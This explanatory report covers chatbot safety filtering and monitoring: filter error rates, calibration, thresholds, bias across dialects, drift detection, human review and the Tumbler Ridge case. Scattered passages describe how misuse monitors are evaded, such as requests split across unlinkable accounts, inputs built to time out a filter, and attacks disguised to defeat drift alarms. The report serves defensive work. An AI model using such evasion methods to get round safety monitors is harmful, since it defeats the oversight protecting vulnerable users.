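Some filters miss harmful content because companies use them for types of harm they were never meant to cover. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general models and four specialised filters on about 1,400 items from seven existing safety tests, half of them harmful. On average, the specialised filters raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma let through most of the harmful items in a test covering fourteen types of harm because its written policy covers only four, a result a buyer could have predicted from the documentation.

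Among the general models, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. For two of the models that Hu examined further, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" turned some results from too strict to too lenient, or the reverse. Anyone using a small general model as a judge should run the test with the options in both orders.

Hu also examined calibration, which is whether a filter's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated filter is 90% confident about each of 100 decisions, about 90 will be correct. All six general models were overconfident. A simple correction, called temperature scaling, divides the score's log-odds by a constant T:

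adjusted score = σ(ln(p / (1 − p)) / T)

Here p is the original score, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. The best values for Hu's models ranged from 2.7 to 9. With T = 6, a score of 99% becomes about 68%. Rescaling the scores reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it left the order of the items unchanged, so it can't help a filter that scores harmless messages above harmful ones.

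A corrected score can still mislead when harmful messages are rarer than in Hu's test, where they made up half the items. If a filter calibrated on such a test gives a message a score of 90%, the odds are nine to one that the message is harmful, assuming harmful and harmless messages are equally common. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

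### Why most flags can be false

The same arithmetic determines a filter's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

If a service receives a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, a filter with Qwen3Guard's detection rate of 94.9% catches 949 harmful messages and misses 51. The number of false flags depends on the filter's false positive rate on the other 999,000 messages.

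| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 949 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 949 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 949 | 100 | 90.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, more than nine flags in ten are wrong because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. Even catching every harmful message would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

Qwen3Guard had no false positives in BELLS-O, but that test had only 300 harmless requests, so the true rate could still be around 1%. This estimate uses the rule of three, as with the 3,000 clean red-team attempts. If the true rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no false positives in n harmless requests is about 5%. Waibl and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method and put the upper limit at 1.3%.

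A perfect score on 300 messages is therefore compatible with every row of the table. A company needs 3,000 harmless messages without a false flag to be reasonably sure that the false-flag rate is below 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%, which is more than most published tests use.

### Setting a threshold for each harm and response

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens when the filter flags a message. Showing nine unnecessary helplines under the chatbot's replies for every necessary one may be acceptable, but the same filter would be unacceptable for suspending accounts.

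The trade can be put into numbers. Suppose a miss is λ times as bad as a false flag, and the filter gives a message a probability p of being harmful. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss, pλ, exceeds the expected cost of a false flag, 1 − p. The threshold is therefore

p = 1 / (1 + λ)

The values below are illustrative choices for the companion company.

| Response | Cost of a false flag | Cost of a miss | λ | Flag above |
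|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline to a user who may be suicidal | A moment's annoyance | A user in danger gets no help | 199 | 0.5% |
| Send that conversation to a trained reviewer | A stranger reads private messages | Nobody notices a user in danger | 49 | 2% |
| Stop a sexual scene on an account that may be a child's | An adult has to prove their age | A child sees sexual material | 19 | 5% |
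| Suspend an account for a forbidden request | A user loses a companion they rely on | The user can try again until the next flag | 1/9 | 90% |

The first two rows concern the same harm and could use the same score, but they need different thresholds because reading somebody's messages does more damage than showing them a phone number. Every threshold, including the vendor's default, implies a number for how bad it is to miss a suicide risk, though people may dislike choosing one.

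The formula works only if the scores are calibrated and adjusted for the product's own base rate. In practice, the company can run the filter on the first half of its test set, list the detection and false-positive rates at each threshold, and calculate how many true and false flags each threshold would produce per day. It can then choose the threshold whose mistakes it is most willing to defend. Some filters offer only a few settings. With Qwen3Guard, counting "controversial" messages as harmful gave the 94.9% detection rate in BELLS-O. Counting them as safe lowered the rate to 82.3%, which would mean about 126 more misses per day in the million-message example.

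Costs can also change which filter is best. Hu calculates the average cost of a filter's mistakes per message as

cost = (1 − b)f + bλm

where m is the share of harmful messages it misses. OLMo looks terrible with its 54% miss rate, but it flagged only 9.8% of harmless items. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, missed 8.7% and flagged 18.6%. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, OLMo is the cheaper choice unless a miss is at least 194 times as bad as a false flag. For rude language it plainly isn't. For suicide it may well be, though a company in that position should really look for a third filter.

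### Who gets wrongly blocked

False-positive rates can also differ between groups of users. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence, much of it from social media. In one study, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. In another, a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, apparently because it treated affectionate insults as real ones.

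The subject of a message can have a similar effect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three specialised filters on English sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of those that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6% respectively, with "controversial" counted as unsafe. These rates are far higher than they would be for chatbot messages, because the researchers picked sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. The sentences about the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

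Stranisci and colleagues also asked two students to judge 500 of the sentences, and the students would have kept 91.3% of the content that the three filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so that figure doesn't estimate the usual error rate. The pattern should still worry the companion company, because if a flag can lead to a message to parents, a false one might out a transgender teenager to parents she hasn't told.

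Filters can also block too little and leave a group unprotected. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters on image generators with 27,696 prompts in standard American English and five other dialects. One filter wrongly flagged harmless prompts in African American English, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful prompts written in dialect. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that a change of language can make filters for agents block too much or too little, and that tests in English revealed neither problem. Open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much, and all the filters that blocked too little had fewer than 10 billion.

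Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the safety vendor Tuteliq, argue that both failures happen because filters judge a message's vocabulary and form instead of what it is being used to do. An adult stranger might write "Don't tell your mum about our chats" to groom a child, while an older brother might write it to protect a birthday surprise. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, using harmful and harmless messages that look alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The study doesn't show that a filter built around behaviour would do better, since nobody has yet made the test sets needed to find out.

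Raising the threshold for a group that the filter flags too often would reduce the excess flags, but Sabadin and colleagues point out that the filter would then miss more of the harm aimed at that group. No threshold works for a filter that is close to guessing, because to catch 90% of harmful messages, it would have to flag about 90% of harmless ones.

A company should therefore break down both error rates by language, dialect and subject, and have native speakers label the messages. If the filter is weak in a language, the company can try a general model for that language, translate messages before filtering them, or limit the automatic response to something mild, such as showing a helpline. It should test these remedies too. If none works, it has a good reason not to launch in that language yet.

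### Watching before acting

In an observe-only trial, the filter runs on live messages and records what it would have done, but changes nothing for users. The company can then get its first good measurement of precision by having people read the flagged messages and count how many are harmful.

The trial also lets the company estimate the false-positive rate by reading only the flagged messages. Suppose the filter checks 30,000 messages and flags 60, and reviewers find that 24 of the 60 are harmful. The other 36 are false flags among almost 30,000 harmless messages, a rate of about 0.12%.

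Misses are much harder to measure. In the million-message example, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter leaves about 989,000 messages unflagged, and 51 of those are harmful. A reviewer who read 5,000 of them at random would have about a 23% chance of finding even one harmful message. The company will learn more by reading messages that scored just below the threshold, running a second filter on the same traffic, and checking whether the filter flagged the conversations that users later reported.

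During an observe-only trial of a filter that detects suicide risk, somebody will read a message from a user in danger, and it would be wrong for the company merely to record it. The company should decide beforehand what reviewers will do in such cases. It should also keep any existing filter switched on during the trial, so that only the new one is passive.

Some companies have promised their customers that nobody will read their messages, so they can't have people check the filter's decisions. Faulkner and colleagues tested a partial substitute, in which a second model estimates whether each decision was correct. The second model learns from public examples, so nobody needs to see private messages. With ten labelled examples in its instructions, GPT-5.4 correctly judged up to 84% of the decisions made by IBM's Granite Guardian filter, which was right only 58% of the time. For Qwen3Guard,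 the figures were 79% and 68%.

The method was better at ranking decisions than at estimating how many were wrong. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using it to pick out doubtful decisions for a stronger automatic check, but warn against treating its scores as the filter's true accuracy. To measure the real error rate, a company could ask some users for permission to read their conversations, although people in distress may be less likely to agree.

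The trial should last long enough to cover weekends, late nights and, for the homework firm, an exam period. The company should write down the conditions for ending the trial, such as a minimum precision for each response and a maximum gap in performance between languages. It can then enforce the mildest responses first, on a small share of accounts, and keep a switch that returns the filter to observation-only mode. It will need to repeat the test later, because a vendor can change a filter without changing its name.

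### When the filter stops working

Every filter will sometimes crash, slow down or lose its connection. Until it recovers, the software must either let incoming messages through, which engineers call "failing open", or stop them, which they call "failing closed". If the company doesn't decide which, the decision is left to whoever writes the code.

On a service with a million messages a day, about 7,000 arrive during a ten-minute filter outage, and about seven of those are harmful. If the service fails open, the model answers those seven without the filter's protection. If it fails closed, everyone gets an error notice, including a user in crisis. For ordinary text, failing open for a few minutes often does less harm, provided that the model has reasonable instructions of its own. Failing closed is better for picture uploads, because a user can wait to share a photo, but the company can't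 undo accepting an image of child abuse. An agent should also wait until the filter is back before it sends money or deletes files.

The companion company can avoid the worst of both choices by keeping a backup filter. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of harmful requests in BELLS-O, with two false positives in 300, and a company can run it on its own machine. During an outage, the company could use that filter for text, switch off romantic role-play and uploads, and display a helpline that doesn't depend on any model. It should also queue the unfiltered messages and check them once the main filter returns.

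A filter can also fail on one message while working normally on the rest. In BELLS-O, an OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b returned no usable verdict on about a fifth of the content requests, mostly because it refused them instead of labelling them. Software that treats a missing verdict as "safe" would let those requests through. An attacker could exploit the same mistake by writing a message so long or strange that the filter runs out of time. When the filter is otherwise working, the safer rule is to send such a message to the backup and hold it if the backup fails too.

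Before launch, someone should switch the filter off and send a few test messages, including one about suicide. This takes an afternoon and shows what a user would see if the filter stopped working.

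## Monitoring conversations, accounts and performance over time

A filter judges only the text it receives, which is usually one message or one exchange. For example, a user of the companion chatbot might mention on Monday that she has lost her job, ask on Thursday who might take her dog, and ask on Saturday for help with a letter to her sister. No sensible filter would flag any of these messages on its own, but a friend who had heard all three would worry about her.

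### Risk that builds up during a conversation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this problem "conversational risk accumulation". Each message stays below the filter's threshold while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe.

One remedy is to rescore the whole conversation after every exchange, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Over 100 exchanges, the classifier would process 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 exchanges, compared with 100 if it checked each exchange only once. Rescoring after every tenth exchange cuts the total to 550, but the company may then notice a danger up to nine exchanges late.

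Scoring each exchange separately and looking for patterns takes less computation than scoring the full conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the average exchange score closely tracked the score for the full conversation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), an analysis of 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations, found that signs of psychological risk tended to recur from one reply to the next and to appear together. One sign is weak evidence of harm, but a company could rescore the full conversation whenever two appear close together. This would still miss the woman with the dog, because her messages are alarming only when read together.

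Areias, Botelho and colleagues at the digital health company Sword Health tested a fuller method in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026). A small classifier reads each new message along with the conversation so far. A reasoning model then checks anything the classifier flags, to rule out figures of speech and problems that are in the past. If it confirms the risk, the software gives the chatbot instructions for a crisis reply. For the test, psychologists labelled simulated conversations in which a language model played patients based on real online posts.

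The system caught 92% of risky conversations but only 57% of individual risky turns, and it wrongly flagged 15% of safe conversations. In 55 of 264 risky conversations, its first flag came at least two turns late, by which time a user could have had several ordinary replies from a chatbot "boyfriend". Some of this lateness is a matter of opinion, since psychologists who agreed that a conversation was risky agreed on where the risk began only 61% of the time. The crisis instructions raised the estimated chance of an appropriate reply from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28% to 88% for a smaller open model.

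Detecting harm in time is also difficult when someone splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 agent transcripts and marked the period between an agent's first harmful step and the completion of its task. Every monitor they tested was poor at locating the harm in split requests. A verdict that comes after the task is complete can't stop it, though it may still justify closing the account.

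### One person, many chats

Many chatbots start each conversation from scratch, so a monitor that reads only the current one will miss signs of danger from earlier ones. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI addresses this with "safety summaries", which are short notes about those earlier signs. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern.

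In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe responses increased by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so 39% could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. These could affect how the chatbot treats the user in later conversations.

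A company can also keep a running score for each account, for example

account score = Σ sᵢ × 0.5^(dᵢ/30)

where sᵢ is the severity of a flag, from 0 to 1, and dᵢ is the number of days since it occurred. Each flag loses half its weight every 30 days. A user with one mild flag of 0.3 every week would eventually reach a score of about 2. That is twice the score of a new user who has just described a suicide plan, and a crime novelist could reach it by writing a chapter a week. A company that alerted parents on this score alone could miss explicit disclosures on new accounts, as ChatGPT did in the October test. Account scores should therefore supplement the rules for single messages, not replace them.

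Some misuse can't be detected even from one person's history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who sought remote jobs under false identities. They asked an AI system for cover letters and interview answers, as honest applicants do, so a provider had to compare many users to find them.

### Users who come back

An account history is useful only while the company knows whose account it is. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). This doesn't always work. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that returned after OpenAI had disrupted it.

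A company can link accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device, or that send unusually similar prompts. But innocent users can be linked this way too. If the homework firm banned every account used on a shared school laptop, one student's offence could lock out thirty others. The firm should require at least two independent links before it bans a second account, and offer an appeal.

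Someone can avoid this method by splitting a request across accounts that nothing connects, so that each account's history looks innocent. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) observes that earlier successes with history-based monitoring came from tests in which the monitor had the whole history.

### Choosing which conversations to read

Reviewers can read only a tiny share of conversations. A random sample shows how common a problem is, but most of the conversations in it will be harmless. A risk-weighted sample includes more conversations with high risk scores, so reviewers find more people in danger, but it exaggerates how common danger is. A company can combine the two samples if it records how it chose each conversation.

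In this illustration, the companion company has a million conversations in a month and enough staff to read 1,000.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Harmful among those read | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 2,000 |
| All others | 990,000 | 500 | 1 | 1,980 |

The reviewers found harm in about 10% of the conversations they read, but the estimate for all traffic is about 0.4%. Almost half of that estimate comes from a single conversation. If the reviewers had missed it, the company would have estimated 2,000 harmful conversations instead of 3,980. By the rule of three, finding no harm in the 500 conversations sampled from the lower-scoring group would still be compatible with nearly 6,000 harmful conversations in that group. The company should publish the range of uncertainty along with the estimate, and use some of its random sample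 to look for kinds of harm that its filters don't cover.

### From conversations to clusters

Anthropic built Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to find patterns across conversations without having people read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works.

Claude first reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details. For the woman's Saturday chat, the answer might be "help writing a letter to a relative". Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters using a method called k-means. K-means places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps.

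Claude next reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a further model check removes any summary that still reveals something private. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings for analysts to browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

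Clio is good at finding accounts that work together. It revealed a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's filters. They had a Claude model rate a random sample of conversations for concern and compared the ratings with the filters' flags, cluster by cluster. The filters wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and combat statistics from *Dungeons & Dragons*, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the team treated the model's ratings as correct, so this method can't reveal a mistake that the model and the filters share.

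Grouping also hides detail. The woman's letter would be lost in a cluster of ordinary letters, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

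The same appendix warns that cluster labels tend to exaggerate harm. Claude may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", and if asked for a problem in every conversation, it will find one. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so their sizes don't reliably show how common a harm is. Mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can check the labels against the conversations. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic had this problem when it let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations.

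### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. To notice over several conversations that a user may be in danger, a company has to keep a record of what she said earlier. That record may describe the worst period of her life, and a thief could steal it, a court could demand it, or a future owner of the company could use it to sell her things. Nearly all the users the company monitors are in no danger. The few who are in danger have the most reason to stop talking if they learn that a stranger might read their messages. Monitoring could then fail to protect them, and everyone else would have given up privacy for no benefit.

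Companies reply that software does most of the reading and that few people can see what it flags. OpenAI's reviewers work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that the tool gives employees no access to raw conversations, but this assurance covers the general study of usage. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and can trace results to accounts, and a small authorised team may then read conversations. Safety work needs this exception, but a company should explain it wherever it gives the assurance.

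Another response is to store less data. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time. The companion company could delete conversations after 30 days and keep only the date, type and severity of each flag for another 60 days. That would limit the damage from a leak, but a reviewer who sees only a series of flags can't tell whether the user is a novelist or a stalker.

Combining data from many people further protects their privacy, though how well is disputed. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. They extracted medical details from artificial chats in their own copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile.

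These replies justify narrow monitoring for severe harms, with limits that users can read in plain language before they confide anything, but not keeping everything in case it proves useful. To start finding out whether people in danger would go silent, a company could compare how often users mention distress before and after it introduces a clear notice.

### What companies publish about misuse

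AI companies publish some of their monitoring findings in threat reports, which describe criminals and government-linked groups they have banned. Other companies can use these reports to look for the same groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance, but none of them is harm to a distressed user. It also says its cases "aren't typical misuse".

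Trends among banned accounts are hard to interpret because of how the accounts are selected. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, chosen because investigators had enough detail about them. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this partly to a real change in what attackers ask for, but accept that better detection may have contributed.

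Totals of banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That number could rise because misuse grew, detection improved, or the company banned more people by mistake.

Threat reports also leave out activity that nobody noticed. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Groups like this often use several platforms and AI models, so each company may have only part of the evidence.

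Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations disclose. The public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. They also collect feedback on security risks more readily than on broader safety concerns. Partnership on AI rated the leading organisations' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate, and the others' as limited. The public would learn more from a yearly prevalence estimate, based on a random sample and published with its range of error, than from another set of case studies.

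### Detecting drift

A filter can also become less accurate without anyone noticing, because a wrong verdict looks like a right one. Labeling a fresh sample every month is the surest check, but it is slow. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a faster warning that needs no labels.

The method keeps a fixed set of filter scores from a normal period and compares it with the most recent scores, for example the last 100. It measures the largest gap between the two sets:

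D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of messages that score x or lower. If 95% of the reference messages score 0.2 or lower but only 70% of recent ones do, D is at least 0.25. The method raises an alarm when D passes a threshold, which Leong set by running the method on message streams that did not change.

Leong ran 800 trials with four filters and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 messages, detection took about 40 messages on average. Conditions were favourable because the traffic switched abruptly from harmless messages to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation of a steady but partial change, the method reached 80% detection only when about 20% of messages changed. An alternative that adds up small deviations over time could detect a change in 4% of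 messages, but took about 930 messages.

False alarms were a larger problem. Their rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong mixed harmless messages from several sources, as they would be in a real product. The homework firm might get an alarm every exam season unless its reference period included an exam season.

The method detects whether scores have changed, not whether the filter has become less accurate. Exam season can change the scores even if the filter is as accurate as before. Attackers can also disguise harmful messages so that their scores look normal. In a small test with 22 attacks designed to fool one of the filters, the alarm on that filter failed in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing the scores with those of a second filter can expose some of these attacks, because text written to fool one filter often doesn't fool another.

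Leong also tried to adjust the filters' decisions automatically after an alarm by giving more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four filters, the software detected so little resemblance that it gave every example the same minimal weight. The adjustment then did almost nothing, and no error message appeared. Simplifying the data first helped in some cases. After a drift alarm, a company should label recent messages rather than rely on automatic adjustment.

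### When the right answer comes late or never

Hospitals have a similar problem with AI that reads scans. Radiology tools made up about 76% of the AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration as of December 2025. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) explains that most monitoring of these tools still relies on reviewing small, hand-labelled samples after the tools have been used. A tool may therefore miss many bleeds before anyone reviews its results.

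The brief proposes comparing the results of a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain with those of five other models. If they disagree, the radiologist gets an immediate warning to take more care. This works without access to the tool's internal data, so a hospital can use it on a product it buys. But agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer, since a poor image could cause all six models to make the same mistake.

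The companion company could likewise run a second suicide-risk filter and send disagreements to its reviewers. It would have less evidence to resolve them than a hospital, where a radiologist can examine the scan and a later scan may show which result was right. The company will rarely learn what happened to a user who stopped writing. Rao and colleagues at NIST quote research describing correct labels for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

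### What practitioners find difficult

The NIST study, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, shows that many organisations are still working out how to monitor at all. Workshop participants described a lack of trusted standards, and some did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. One said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The study shows which problems practitioners raise, but not how often each one prevents monitoring.

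Companies share information about incidents poorly, partly because nobody has agreed on what counts as an incident or where to report it. They may also hold back information to avoid lawsuits, protect trade secrets or keep privacy promises to customers. A deployer may therefore discover a failure that the developer and its other customers never hear about.

Cost is also a barrier, because monitoring needs computing power, reviewers and staff who understand AI. Participants said that companies have little incentive to build it unless customers will pay for it. Pop-up surveys are a cheaper substitute, but users tend to ignore them or answer only when they are unhappy.

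Participants also found it unclear what the plan is once monitoring detects an anomaly. The companion company can settle much of this in advance. It should name the person who receives a drift alarm. That person should first check whether a vendor has changed the filter or the model, then whether one language or group of users accounts for the drift. If neither explains it, reviewers should label 200 recent messages that day, and the same person should have the authority to switch to the backup filter in the meantime.

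## Deciding what to do when a conversation is flagged

Companies need to prepare for a flag about a person as much as for a drift alarm, because whoever receives it at two in the morning will have little time to work out what is fair. If the companion company's monitoring flags the woman who asked who might take her dog, the company could do anything from changing the chatbot's next reply to calling the police.

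The table lists the main responses from mildest to strongest. The standards and times are suggestions for the companion company.

| Response | Evidence it should require | Time allowed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer reply | A slightly raised filter score | Before the user sees the answer | A stiff or overcautious answer |
| Crisis information | Any plausible sign that the user is in danger | The same reply | A moment's annoyance |
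| Warning | A message that probably breaks a rule | The same conversation | An innocent user feels accused |
| Ending the chat | Repeated signs of a wish to hurt others, after safer replies have failed | A few messages | The user loses a conversation that may have been calming them |
| Human review | A score above the review threshold, or a pattern across chats | 15 minutes if someone may be in immediate danger, otherwise a day | A stranger reads private messages |
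| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | A reviewer finds signs of acute distress | An hour | Somebody learns a secret, and may be the person causing the distress |
| Ban | A reviewer finds a serious violation | The same day | An innocent user loses the account, or the company loses sight of a dangerous one |
| Referral to the police | Two trained people find a credible risk of serious harm | Minutes if the danger is immediate, otherwise a day | Police question or arrest an innocent person |

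A company doesn't have to try these in order. The woman with the dog should get a helpline at once, while a reviewer reads her conversations.

Software can handle the first two responses alone, since mistakes do so little harm. But the model may not keep giving safer replies. OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety performance can degrade in longer interactions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. The companion company should therefore repeat its crisis instructions to the model at every turn after a flag.

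A warning works better if it also directs the user to help. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes tools the company announced in November 2026, which include messages to interrupt harmful behaviour and tell people where to get help.

OpenAI also said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way. Cutting off a user who keeps returning to a fantasy of attacking a school is sensible, because each further reply might feed the fantasy. It would be a bad way to treat a suicidal user, who could take it as one more rejection.

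Parents can sometimes help more than a company can. OpenAI already alerts them to signs of acute distress, and in August it planned to add alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. But a teenager may be in distress because a parent is abusing them. Before notifying parents, reviewers should check whether the conversation mentions danger at home and, if it does, have another adult or a child-protection service to turn to.

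### How OpenAI reviews a flag

OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety gives a fairly complete outline of the company's process. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists, look for possible violations. When they flag a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged text, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time.

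The reviewer can dismiss the flag, treat it as low priority, find a violation, or escalate the case. If OpenAI finds an offence that justifies a ban, it aims to cut off the user's access immediately. The user can appeal.

Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm in more detail, using structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user doesn't need to name a target, a weapon and a date, because people planning violence may not tell a chatbot all three.

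Conversations that show distress are handled differently. If the user is a teenager, linked parents may receive an alert with only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. In April, OpenAI was also preparing a "trusted contact" feature that lets adults name someone to be told when they may need support. This would help the woman with the dog only if she had named someone before her life went wrong. The process the post describes for referring cases to the police doesn't cover her, because she is a danger only to herself.

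Separating bans from referrals is sound, because a ban depends on whether someone broke a rule and a referral on what they may do next. Having a person read the context should also remove many false flags. But the post omits review times, error rates, and who makes the final decision when reviewers disagree. A company copying this process would have to fill in these details, and the last is now a central issue in court.

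### How many reviewers it takes

Human review is expensive at the scale of a popular chatbot. In the earlier example of a million messages a day, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate raised 10,939 flags. At three minutes each, reading them takes about 547 hours, or 68 eight-hour shifts. To cover weekends too, the company would need about 96 full-time reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. They would spend about 500 of the 547 hours a day on harmless messages.

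| False-positive rate | Flags per day | Hours of review | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,939 | 547 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 1,948 | 97 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 1,049 | 52 | 7 |

A better filter or a second automatic check is therefore worth a lot of money. If the second check removed 90% of the false flags and wrongly removed 5% of the true ones, about 1,901 flags would remain, which would take 95 hours to read. Reviewers would not see the 47 harmful messages a day that the check wrongly removed.

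Three minutes is enough to recognise song lyrics, but not to understand months of conversation. If one flag in a hundred needs a 45-minute investigation, that adds 82 hours of work a day in the 1% case.

Even a small staff shortage can cause long delays. If the team can read 10,000 flags a day, around the clock and in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 939 a day. After a week, a new flag waits almost 16 hours, which is too long for someone who plans to die that night. The companion company should put possible suicide and violence at the front of the queue and track the longest wait in that group instead of the average for all flags. When the queue gets too long, the company should openly drop the least serious categories rather than ask reviewers to read faster.

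### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known dispute over a flag concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected her ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

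On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a column by a Korean lawyer, puts the number of injured at 27.

After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The company gave that account to the police. O'Leary promised stronger detection of returning users, a direct contact for the Canadian police, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

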